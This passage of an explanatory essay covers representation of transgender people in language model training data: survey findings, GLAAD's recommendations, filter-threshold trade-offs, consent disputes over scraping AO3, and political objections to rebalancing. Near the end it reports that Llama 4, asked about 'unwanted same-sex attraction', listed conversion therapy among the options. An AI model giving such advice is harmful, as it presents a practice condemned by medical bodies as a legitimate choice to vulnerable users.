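Forty-one respondents wanted stories about gender minorities to mention hardship more often than stories about other people do, because that would reflect real life, and 16 wanted it mentioned less often. Respondents also disagreed about reclaimed slurs. If a user was clearly using a slur in a reclaimed way, 69 thought the model should answer and repeat the word where relevant, but only 27 thought so if the user's intent was unclear. Exactly half agreed that a model should never produce a reclaimed slur. A developer who consulted only three or four people could easily misjudge what the community wants.

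The survey is about what models write, so its answers don't translate directly into rules for a corpus. Most respondents chose proportional representation in stories, but a proportional corpus wouldn't necessarily produce it, since later training also shapes a model's output. The workshop participants voted on which harms to tackle first, and Ungless and colleagues grouped the top choices into four priorities: models should contradict harmful statements by users, include people who aren't white or Western, avoid misinformation, especially dangerous medical advice, and not help anyone use transgender people as a political weapon. More training text might help with some of these, but none of them is a request for it. Only 13 of the 110 respondents said they had had a bad experience with a language model related to transgender or non-binary topics, though 31 were unsure.

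GLAAD first recommends that companies train on datasets that "meaningfully reflect LGBTQ people and lived experiences" and pay outside experts to help choose them. Its other recommendations are to audit AI agents for discrimination, keep humans in charge of moderation, protect privacy, and give independent researchers access to data. The report doesn't say how much text would be enough or how to measure it. Its figures on hostile output are for gay people and come from GPT-2 and Llama 2, which it acknowledges are old models.

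Stranisci and colleagues go further and recommend data sovereignty, a principle from Indigenous politics under which a community controls the collection and use of data about it. Indigenous nations often have governments that can exercise this control, but transgender people have no organization that could give or refuse permission for all of them.

### What looser filters let in

Filters that delete less also let through more pornography and abuse. In an invented example, a crawl has 10,000 pages that mention transgender people, 20% of them harmful, and a million other pages, 5% of them harmful. At a strict threshold, the filter removes 90% of harmful pages, 12% of harmless pages that mention transgender people and 3% of other harmless pages. At a lenient threshold, it removes 60%, 2% and 0.5% of these groups, respectively.

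| Pages | Before filtering | Left at the strict threshold | Left at the lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention transgender people, harmless | 8,000 | 7,040 | 7,840 |
| Mention transgender people, harmful | 2,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Other, harmless | 950,000 | 921,500 | 945,250 |
| Other, harmful | 50,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

Moving to the lenient threshold keeps 800 more harmless pages about transgender people, raising the subject's share of the corpus from 0.78% to 0.89%. It also admits 15,600 more harmful pages, 600 of which mention transgender people. Representation improves by a simple count, but abuse and pornography would make up about 9% of the pages about transgender people that a model is trained on, up from about 3%.

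One proposal is to keep the strict threshold and have people correct the filter's mistakes. At that threshold, the filter removes 2,760 pages that mention transgender people. A person who spent a minute on each could find and restore the 960 harmless ones in 46 hours. In a real crawl the size of C4, with about 1.1 million documents containing "transgender", the same rates would mean about 5,000 hours of reading. A large company could afford that, or could use the reviewers' decisions to train a better filter.

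Another answer is that some exposure to abuse may be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of OLMo-1B on the same clean text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. Copies trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text but were better at recognising toxicity. The researchers then adjusted the models' internal activity during text generation to steer them away from toxicity. With this adjustment, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text produced less toxic text than the model trained on none.

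The experiment used a small model, and the approach depends on the developer steering the model. Anyone who used the model without steering would get the more toxic version. Steering can also do damage, since Xu and colleagues found that a related method made GPT-2 much worse at predicting harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

Strict filters don't catch everything. In the 2026 audit, one moderation model flagged 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning to some group, even though each had passed all four pretraining filters. Some of these were probably false alarms.

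### Deadnames, outing and consent

Better representation can conflict with privacy. An old news story may contain a person's deadname, and a forum post may reveal to a reader who recognises the details that its author is transgender. A participant in Ungless and colleagues' workshop pointed out that someone whose deadname comes up could lose a promotion, a job or their safety. A developer who seeks out text by transgender authors also creates a new risk, because a list of the documents identifies their authors as transgender.

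GLAAD argues that privacy and inclusion support each other. It wants companies to use information about identity only if people have opted in, never to guess it from behaviour, and to build training datasets with community organisations. A company could follow all three rules if the organisations asked writers for their work, but not if it took the easier approach of searching the web for transgender authors.

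Researchers can ask authors for consent on a small scale. For *FicSim*, Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built a research dataset of long fiction with authors' informed consent, which they treat as ongoing rather than given once. A pretraining corpus would need far more text, and requiring consent would shrink the supply. If one in twenty AO3 authors agreed, and they wrote as many works as the average author, 630,000 of 12.6 million works would be available. If an author withdrew consent after training, a researcher could delete the story from the dataset, but as Maini and colleagues note, making a model unlearn something is difficult and perhaps impossible.

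Collecting stories without asking their writers can provoke strong objections, as it did with Archive of Our Own (AO3) in 2025. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* describes a collection by a user called nyuuzyou that contained the full text of each story, as well as its author, tags and warnings. According to *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an article on the fan-written wiki Fanlore, the news broke on 15 April and drew widespread condemnation. By 23 April, copyright complaints had got every copy on Hugging Face deleted or disabled, but nyuuzyou had already uploaded the data elsewhere. Hugging Face has since hosted *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, a collection by another user, trentmkelly. It leaves out the stories but describes about 13 million works, and it lists training language models among its purposes.

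The Organization for Transformative Works, AO3's parent organisation, says in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that it can't remove the site's stories from existing datasets and can only try to reduce future collection. Its request to Common Crawl protects writers who object, but it also keeps one of the largest bodies of writing by gender minorities out of new crawls. Someone who thinks representation should benefit the people represented will find it hard to justify using their writing against their wishes to increase their share of the training text.

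### The political objection

Critics say that adding text about a chosen group, or loosening filters for it, builds a political position into a product that should be neutral. The US government has taken a similar view since January 2025, when President Trump signed an order calling for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Another order that July directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. It cited "transgenderism" as an example of a concept that developers had wrongly built into models, and criticized the manipulation of "racial or sexual representation" in their output. The July order applies to what models write for the government, not to training text, but it gives companies that want federal contracts a reason not to advertise any rebalancing.

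Critics are right that some of this work is political. GLAAD writes that "neutrality is no longer an option". Ungless and colleagues say their goal is equity, meaning that they want to promote marginalised people's interests, rather than equal treatment. Of their 104 respondents, 79 wanted models to side with transgender people on bathroom use, and 29 of those wanted models to leave out the other side.

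Supporters of rebalancing can reply that no corpus is neutral to begin with. OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight in GPT-3's training, and Google used a stock-photo company's word list to help decide what to include in C4. Critics can answer that a developer who favours Wikipedia for its quality isn't choosing between groups of people, even if the choice affects them unequally.

GLAAD also argues that neutrality can produce bad advice. In April 2025 Meta announced that its models would present both sides of contentious issues. GLAAD then asked Llama 4 about "unwanted same-sex attraction", and the model listed conversion therapy, which the major American medical organisations condemn, among the approaches some people explore. This was a single answer about sexual orientation, and there is no evidence that the new policy caused it. But it illustrates that a model will get some facts wrong if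 it treats every question as having two equally good sides.

The objection applies to some proposals much more than others. Stopping a filter from deleting harmless pages just because they contain the word "sex" corrects an error, and it also restores breastfeeding guides and articles by people who oppose transgender women's access to women's sport. Publishing flag rates adds no text. A developer who pays for new text until a group exceeds its share of the population is choosing whose writing a model should learn from, and has to justify that choice.
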